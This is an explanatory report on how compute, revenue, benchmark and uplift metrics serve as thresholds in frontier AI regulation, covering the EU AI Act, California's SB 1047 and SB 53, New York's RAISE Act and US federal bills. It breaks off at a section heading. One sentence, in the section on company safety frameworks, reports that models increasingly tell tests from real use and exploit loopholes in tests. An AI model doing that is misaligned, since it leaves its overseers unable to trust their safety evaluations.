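# How the choice of capability metrics shapes AI regulation and developers' safety commitments

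## What a threshold measures and why rules need one

Governments and AI companies have written a growing number of rules for advanced general-purpose AI models, which can hold a conversation, write software and answer scientific questions. Most of the rules apply only when a measured quantity passes a set level, called a threshold. The quantity may be the computation used to train a model, the model's score on a test, or the revenue of the company that built it. The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 American executive order set a threshold of 10^26. Companies also use thresholds in their own safety policies, mostly defined by what a model can do.

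Legislators worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or that its developer could lose control of it. Nobody can directly measure the probability of these outcomes, so a rule has to use a measurable proxy, such as one of the quantities above, in the hope that it rises and falls with the danger. That hope is much better founded for some proxies than for others.

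### The work a trigger does

Suppose a law said only that developers must keep dangerous models secure. A company planning a new model could not tell in advance whether the law applied to it. If an inspector and the company disagreed about whether the finished model was dangerous, they would have no agreed fact to settle the matter, and the company's opinion would usually prevail because it knows far more about the model. A numerical threshold avoids much of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside inspection of AI companies, observes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for the companies concerned. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly says that computation is a popular measure in law because it lets regulators identify potentially dangerous systems in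 advance, if imperfectly.

A metric may determine whom a rule covers, when a safeguard is due, or whether the safeguard is good enough. A metric that works tolerably for one of these purposes can be useless for another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) matches a kind of threshold to each purpose. It proposes using computation as a first filter to find the models that deserve a closer look. A capability threshold, which describes something a model can do, would trigger extra safeguards. A risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, would ideally determine how much remaining risk to accept.

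Other industries have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. Koessler and her co-authors would like something similar for AI, but they concede that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on. They advise using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then deciding mainly by capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that company policies typically contain no explicit numerical risk limit. There is also no established mechanism for checking, before a release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

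How serious an objection to a metric is depends on what the threshold is used for. A training run of more than 10^25 operations is poor evidence that a model is dangerous. This matters little if the threshold only determines which developers must run safety tests, but it would be a serious objection to a law that banned every model above the threshold.

### Six kinds of metric

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. One Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week of continuous use. Developers plan large training runs closely, so they can estimate the total before training starts. The firm that rents out the chips can check it from usage records without seeing the model or its data. *Training Compute Thresholds*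 (2024) lists both among the reasons to regulate by compute.

A rule of thumb gives the total for most large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in which it takes in text. The six comes from counting. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter; working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again. Now take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

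6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the EU threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so its developer has the heavier duties. The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

This figure is a little less precise than it looks. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for developers, accepts any method whose result the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the developer could be above the threshold while reporting in good faith that it was below. A developer can check the total with a second method, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. About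 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for six weeks at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, would also give 9 × 10^24.

More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these links is loose. *Training Compute Thresholds* itself calls compute a very crude proxy for risk. The Commission's guidelines similarly call it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

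Rules can use two measures of money, training cost and revenue. Training cost follows compute closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and 10^26 at about $70 million, assuming an optimistic price for renting chips and excluding staff and earlier experiments. An auditor can inspect a developer's budget before training and its bill afterwards. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed sum buys more of it each year. Revenue measures the company rather than any particular model. It is available from the accounts before a training run begins, and rules usually include it to spare small firms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", one above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

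A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Developers can run one on a partly trained model, but the score that matters is the finished model's. Anyone with access to the model can repeat a public benchmark, but its questions can also end up in the next model's training data. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. Once most models score near the top, a benchmark has reached saturation and can no longer distinguish between them.

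An uplift trial tests the actual worry more directly than a benchmark does. Researchers give two groups the same task, let one group use the model, and compare the results. The trial needs suitable volunteers and a finished or nearly finished model, so it happens late and costs more than a benchmark. Outsiders can repeat it only if the developer gives them the right access, which for dangerous subjects may mean a version of the model without its usual refusals. Anthropic ran such trials with novices when it assessed the biological risks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

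A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can finish at a stated success rate, measured by the working time a person would need. Evaluators can measure it once they have a working model, and others can repeat the measurement if they have the same tasks and access. The metric is appealing because readers who have never seen a benchmark can understand hours. Bengio and colleagues used similar terms in February 2026, when they reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before.

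Unlike the other metrics, the pace of AI progress describes a laboratory or the whole field. Measuring it requires comparing how fast research or capabilities advance now with how fast they advanced before, which takes a baseline and some months of waiting. Companies use it because several fear that AI will speed up the development of better AI. But those companies hold much of the evidence, and leading developers already use models more capable than any the public can try, so outsiders have little to check a company's figure against.

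Compute and revenue figures, which regulators can get early and verify through third parties, are only indirect indicators of danger. Uplift trials measure danger much more directly, but their results come late and usually from the developer.

### How a threshold goes wrong

A threshold gives a false positive when it burdens a model that poses little risk, and a false negative when it misses a dangerous one. Suppose the invented model with 20 trillion tokens learned from repetitive, low-quality text and turned out mediocre at everything. The heavier duties would still apply, which would be a false positive. A much smaller model trained mainly on virology papers might be of real help to someone making a pathogen but fall far below the threshold, which would be a false negative. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce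 the total, such as quick exemptions by technically competent regulators or several thresholds side by side, but they expect some imprecision to remain. Where to set the threshold therefore depends partly on which error one minds more, and a start-up facing the cost of an audit may well disagree with a public health official about that.

Capabilities are also hard to test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability is what social scientists call a construct, something that nobody can measure directly, as one can measure height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's success on such questions does not predict how it would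 do with larger numbers. For that paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and just 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without an error margin, nobody applying a rule based on test scores can tell whether a model two points under the limit is really under it.

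*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Two tests of the same thing should rank models similarly, and tests of different things should agree less. Capability tests often did not fit this pattern. Reasoning tests agreed about as well with other kinds of capability test as with each other. The accuracy rankings from BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A developer might therefore pass a bias threshold set on BBQ just by improving its model's reasoning. Tests of safety concepts often agreed only weakly with one another, which is harder to interpret because their makers may have meant different and equally defensible things by the same word.

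A valid test may stop being valid once its result has consequences. This is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. For example, when the published measure of English secondary schools was the number of exam passes at grade C or above, schools concentrated on pupils at the boundary between D and C. The number of passes could rise even if other pupils learned no more than before.

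Gaming a metric means changing the score without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that compute is harder to game than benchmarks. A developer might change a benchmark score while leaving the model much the same, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. This argument is sound, but it assumes that methods don't change and that capability comes from training. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and a training threshold does not count those operations. The same amount of training compute therefore comes to indicate a different level of capability than it did when the rule was new, even if nobody games the metric.

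### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Companies set most of the capability thresholds now in use through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that match capabilities to the safeguards they require. These frameworks center on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can give novices serious help with a biological weapon, the developer will add specified security and monitoring or hold the model back. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended much the same practice, in which developers set thresholds and safeguards in advance and are prepared to pause.

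The practice spread at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed them to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to explain how they had chosen them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The companies could choose whether to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting of use or other relevant factors, but the text says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

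By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds. Most of these thresholds describe the capability in words, which leaves room for argument, while xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored only 54 per cent, which was still triple the median.

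The thresholds have nonetheless changed what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed one, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Such doubt may well become more common, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain few, and no standard audit exists. Regulation has begun to incorporate the frameworks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities.

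## The American line at 10^26 operations

Since 2023, American lawmakers have mostly set their threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the European threshold. The number first had legal force in a presidential order that lasted less than fifteen months. California and New York then wrote it into statute, and members of both parties in Congress have proposed it too. No known model had reached 10^26 operations when the order came out, but leading developers now routinely exceed that level. Lawmakers have kept the threshold and added financial tests alongside it.

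### From a white paper to an executive order

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Nobody could have administered this as a rule, because a developer does not know before training how powerful a system will be, and the letter included no way to measure power.

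*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than twenty co-authors, proposed safety standards, registration and perhaps licences for developers of "frontier" models. It defined these as models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. As one simple way to identify them, it suggested a threshold on training compute, which officials could check, and gave 10^26 operations as an example.

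Several of the authors worked for companies that such rules would cover. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage were at OpenAI, Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Sara Hooker at Cohere. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks. The companies had an obvious stake in where the threshold was set, and one above every released model would place no burden on them at first. But they were also the most likely to cross it, and OpenAI was openly advocating licences for powerful models at the time, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Hooker later turned against the idea and, in a 2024 essay, called compute thresholds, as governments were then using them, shortsighted and likely to fail.

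President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained, or planned, with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". They had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as high. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. Running continuously at that peak, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

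The order does not explain why the threshold was set at 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and no publicly known model had taken more than 10^26. Officials may have wanted to hear about the next generation of models without putting duties on the current one. Developers who crossed the threshold only had to file reports. The number was also provisional, because the order required the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports at the same threshold, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

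### SB 1047 and the price of a training run

By then California had already tried to impose much heavier duties at the same threshold. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and accept outside audits.

The first version of the bill covered models trained on more than 10^26 operations and also any model expected to perform about as well, on common benchmarks, as one trained on that much compute in 2024. Under the second clause, the law would still have applied if better training methods let developers get the same performance from 10^25 operations. But a developer could not have been sure before training whether its model would be covered, and the answer would have depended on the choice of benchmarks.

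Wiener dropped the clause as the bill moved through the legislature. The final version covered a model only if it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A new state board would have overseen the law and could have updated its scope by regulation, according to the September analysis of the later SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The same passage wrongly describes FLOP as operations "per second".

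The cost test reassured start-ups, but it also made the effective compute threshold depend on the price of computing. At the optimistic rental price used in *Training Compute Thresholds*, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. The bill would therefore not have covered a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the compute threshold but costs less than $100 million. If computing became half as expensive, $100 million would buy 2.9 × 10^26 operations, and the effective threshold would double without a vote. That suits a legislator who wants to cover only the richest developers, but it works poorly if the danger depends on what the model can do, because cheaper chips don't make a model safer.

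No released model exceeded either version of the threshold while the legislature debated the bill. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had the largest training run with published figures. It had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 38% of the threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where capabilities were heading. He wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in the committee's July 2025 analysis). He then appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement,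 and they reported in June 2025.

### How SB 53 shrank

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, required much less. Developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, but the state would not set standards for either. Even so, the bill's coverage narrowed considerably between July and September 2025.

| | Text of 8 July | After the July committee amendments | Text of 5 September |
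|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the full duties | Any that had trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | The same, if annual revenue exceeded $100 million | The same, if annual revenue exceeded $500 million |
| Models covered | All the developer's general-purpose models, though it could explain why some posed no material catastrophic risk | Unchanged | Only models above 10^26 operations |
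| Who could change the definition | The Attorney General, by regulation | Unchanged | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The committee added the $100 million revenue test by amendment "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Under the July wording, a developer below that revenue would have had no duties, however large its model. The September text raised the test to $500 million but also created lighter duties for every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. The change therefore exempted a company with $300 million in revenue from publishing a safety framework, but gave one with $20 million some duties that it would not have had in July.

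A smaller developer must publish a report when it releases a model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The report need not describe any assessment of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Because the model report is due only on release, a small laboratory that trains a very capable model and uses it only internally does not have to publish one. Large frontier developers, by contrast, must regularly send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state.

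Leaving out models below the compute threshold probably mattered more than the revenue figure, though it drew less attention. Under the July text, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations would have had to report on its other general-purpose models too. The September text requires reports only on models that are themselves above the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model on 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its output to train a second, cheaper one on 5 × 10^25. The second may be nearly as capable as the first and have far more users. Under the July text, the developer would have had to report on both, or explain why the smaller model was harmless. Now the developer has to report only on the first. If the smaller model is involved in a critical safety incident, the law encourages a report but does not require one.

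The third change affects whether the law can keep up with the technology. The July text allowed, but did not require, the Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer by January 2027 and annually after that. If the office issued no regulation, the existing definition would stay in force. Any new definition was to reflect changes in the technology and, where possible, let companies determine early and easily whether it covered them, in a way that outsiders could verify. The Attorney General could not extend it to poorly funded developers or to those well behind the frontier. If the office found that such developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, it could only propose a remedy to the Legislature.

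The Department of Technology can only advise. It must assess the evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", first by 1 January 2027 and then annually. Lawmakers can ignore the advice, and if they agree with it, they still have to pass a bill. Most California statutes take effect on the first of January after the year's session, so advice delivered at the start of 2027 would usually change the law in 2028 at the earliest. There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would otherwise have decided whom the office could sue, and companies may reasonably prefer a definition that only an elected legislature can alter. But the arrangement fits poorly with the call in the veto message for rules able to keep pace with the technology.

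How much this matters depends on how fast the technology advances. The committee's September analysis quotes a projection that by 2026 some models would use about 100 times as much training compute as models did in 2023. A hundred times GPT-4's estimated total is 2 × 10^27 operations, twenty times the threshold. The threshold, which began well above every known model, would then be well below the largest ones and would gradually cover developers far from the frontier. The revenue test exempts most of those developers from the full duties, but it doesn't address the opposite problem, in which better methods let someone build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations.

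The committee's September analysis lists all three changes as amendments made "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It does not identify which organisations sought which changes. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both business groups, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Three advocacy groups (Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) sponsored it, and Anthropic was among its supporters. The committee cautioned that some of these positions might predate the latest amendments. Newsom signed the bill at the end of September 2025.

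### New York's version

New York's legislature had passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in computing costs. It also addressed the cheaper second model in the example above. A model made by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs, counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. The drafters had evidently seen that distillation can produce a capable model at low cost once an expensive one exists.

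Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states' laws have nearly the same coverage, so companies do not have to work out two sets of definitions, but a developer not covered by one will usually not be covered by the other.

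### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53's revenue test is partly a move to entity-based regulation, in which the developer's characteristics determine whether the rules apply. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a full case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, June 2025). They favoured spending on AI research and development as a trigger over the size of any one training run.

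Much of what worries a regulator is how a company behaves, including how it guards its models against theft, what it lets them do internally, and whether employees can raise an alarm. These practices aren't tied to a particular model. If a company releases a dozen versions a year, some trained from scratch and others adapted from earlier ones, a regulator applying a model-based rule has to decide whether each version is covered, while a company-based rule requires only one decision. A trigger set at, say, a billion dollars of spending would also exempt a university group or start-up that does one large training run.

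Revenue is also easier to audit than the number of operations used in training, at least for firms that already publish their accounts. SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, which prevents a company from avoiding the revenue threshold by splitting into smaller ones.

A small developer can still be a capable one. *Frontier AI Regulation* had defined its subject by dangerous capabilities, and a company's income is a poor measure of those. Revenue is the weaker of the two financial triggers because it measures sales, and a laboratory may do years of research before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 essay from the policy group Canary, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. His later company, Safe Superintelligence, was worth $32 billion by the essay's account, but a rule based only on revenue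 would not reach it until it had customers. SB 53 also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose sales take off in February does not become a large frontier developer until the following January.

A threshold based on research spending largely avoids both difficulties, since nobody can train many large models without paying for computers and staff. It still misses a firm that distils a leading model for a few million dollars, because somebody else paid for most of the research. Whether that gap is serious depends on the rule's purpose. Rules on internal governance and protection for employees who report problems mainly need to cover large companies. But a rule meant to stop models from helping people make biological weapons must also cover the small firm, which regulators would not identify by its revenue or research budget.

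Lawmakers can combine the tests, as California has done. Each added test reduces the number of developers covered if they must meet all the tests, but increases it if meeting any one is enough. American lawmakers have nearly always required developers to meet all the tests before the heaviest duties apply, so the compute threshold has mostly narrowed a group of companies that financial tests had already made small.

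### The bills before Congress

The first federal proposals set their threshold by compute alone. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory government testing for developers of models above 10^26 operations. Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that the Department of Energy would run the programme, and that no model above the threshold could go on the market without taking part.

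In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, with a $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers. It would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This draft was the target of the Canary essay's complaint about revenue-only tests.

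Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with more detailed rules about who is covered. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must meet basic transparency requirements and report incidents. (The printed bill has "10✖26", which read literally is 260.) The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

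A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion, and it must retain a licensed outside body for continuing checks. According to Canary's essay, about five companies are in the top tier. Officials would apply these tests on the first of every month, using a rolling three-year window, which would remove most of the delay in California's calendar-year rule.

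Canary's essay welcomes the spending test as a way to catch developers with modest sales and enormous budgets. The test catches only some of them, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion and sold nothing remains in the lowest tier. It would have to submit reports, which is an improvement on the June draft, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. Replacing "both" with "either" would cover such laboratories, but it would also bring in companies that have large AI revenues and train fairly little.

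Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, and would have to review them at least every two years. The stated aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" among other things. Cheaper hardware may well justify a higher threshold, since it brings more ordinary developers over the old one. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, since they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it. Canary asked the sponsors to reverse this and let the compute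 threshold fall.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was referred in July to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious bills on frontier AI. The others are the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with tests for advanced AI and the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep SB 53 and its definitions wherever they were stricter.

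Hashim and colleagues distinguish the bills more by the powers they would create than by whom they would cover. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require a licence before the release of an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent bodies for testing. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release.

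The threshold matters much more for a licensing law than it did for the 2023 order. A company wrongly covered by Executive Order 14110 had to file some reports, while a company wrongly covered by a licensing law might have to delay a product for months. If the law wrongly missed a company, that company could release a dangerous model without permission.

SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs used to develop a model. The inputs could presumably include compute, which can be counted. Growth in capabilities has no agreed unit, so the centre or the companies would have to choose one, and much of the law's force would depend on that choice. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues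 think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes", and her office's November announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), contains no compute or revenue figure.

Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Congress is also not close to passing the bill. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. If the outgoing Congress does not pass SAFE, the bill will lapse in the first days of January 2027 and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

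## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

The European threshold of 10^25 operations is lower than the American one and has a different legal effect. In California, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer regardless of what the model can do. Under the EU AI Act, training compute is only evidence of capability, and a developer may argue that the evidence is misleading in its case. Negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023. Governments and experts have since pressed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update it, but it remains in force.

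### How a model comes under the heavier duties

The EU AI Act's heavier duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

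High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The European Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 might not qualify if a developer released it today.

The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced, because officials would find it hard to judge every new model individually. Developers must estimate the total before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, so it may learn of a model before it is trained. If the estimate falls short, they must keep counting while they develop the model, because later fine-tuning adds to the total.

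When notifying the Commission, a developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. This rebuttal is meant for cases like the mediocre model imagined earlier, trained on 20 trillion tokens of repetitive text. Its developer could submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training had not finished. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 operations has a better chance than one at 10^26. The heavier duties apply while the Commission decides.

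Safeguards do not exempt a model from the systemic-risk class. If a model could help someone attack a power grid but its safeguards block such requests, the Commission still treats it as a systemic-risk model and counts the safeguards as part of how the developer manages the risk. This is sensible, since safeguards can fail or be removed, and a developer whose model was exempted because of its safeguards would no longer have a duty to maintain them.

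The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. According to a summary by the Austrian regulator RTR, the criteria also include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

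Designation can cover only some of the risky models that a compute threshold misses. It could cover a model that performs as well as the leading ones but was trained with less compute. But the rules apply only to general-purpose models, and the Commission excludes models that are competent at only a narrow set of tasks. The small virology model imagined earlier might therefore escape designation, however dangerous it was.

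The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Commission adopts and the European Parliament or the member states can block. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission may raise or lower it, while the American official in the FRONTIER Act could only raise it. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

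### What counts as training compute

The act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training but doesn't list everything this includes. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells developers that, as a general rule, they should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

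Synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another, has a large effect on the total. Developers must count the operations used to generate it, including those spent on output they discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. They do not have to count the operations used to train the model that generated the data, test safety, run failed experiments, or train auxiliary models that score outputs during training.

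Suppose a developer trains a small model on 6 × 10^24 operations, using 2 trillion tokens written by a larger model with 400 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text costs

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

and the total is 7.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. If the developer instead generates 20 trillion tokens and keeps only the best tenth, the text costs 1.6 × 10^25 and the total is 2.2 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold. In both cases the larger model's own training, which may have taken 10^26 operations or more, counts for nothing, although the small model's abilities derive from it. The exception for public data also seems to let the second developer get back under the threshold by publishing what it generated.

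Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission presumes a change is significant when it uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. It made the threshold relative to the original compute because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more operations than training a small one on the same text. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were yet big enough to meet the test.

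For a model originally trained on 3 × 10^26 operations, the limit for modifications is 10^26. But many developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure for a systemic-risk model, the limit becomes a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which in this example is thirty times lower.

There is also a gap when a modification takes a model over the threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained on 9 × 10^24 operations and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The original developer's model is below the threshold, and the modifier has added less than a third of the original compute, so apparently neither has the heavier duties. But the one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.

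### How negotiators reached 10^25

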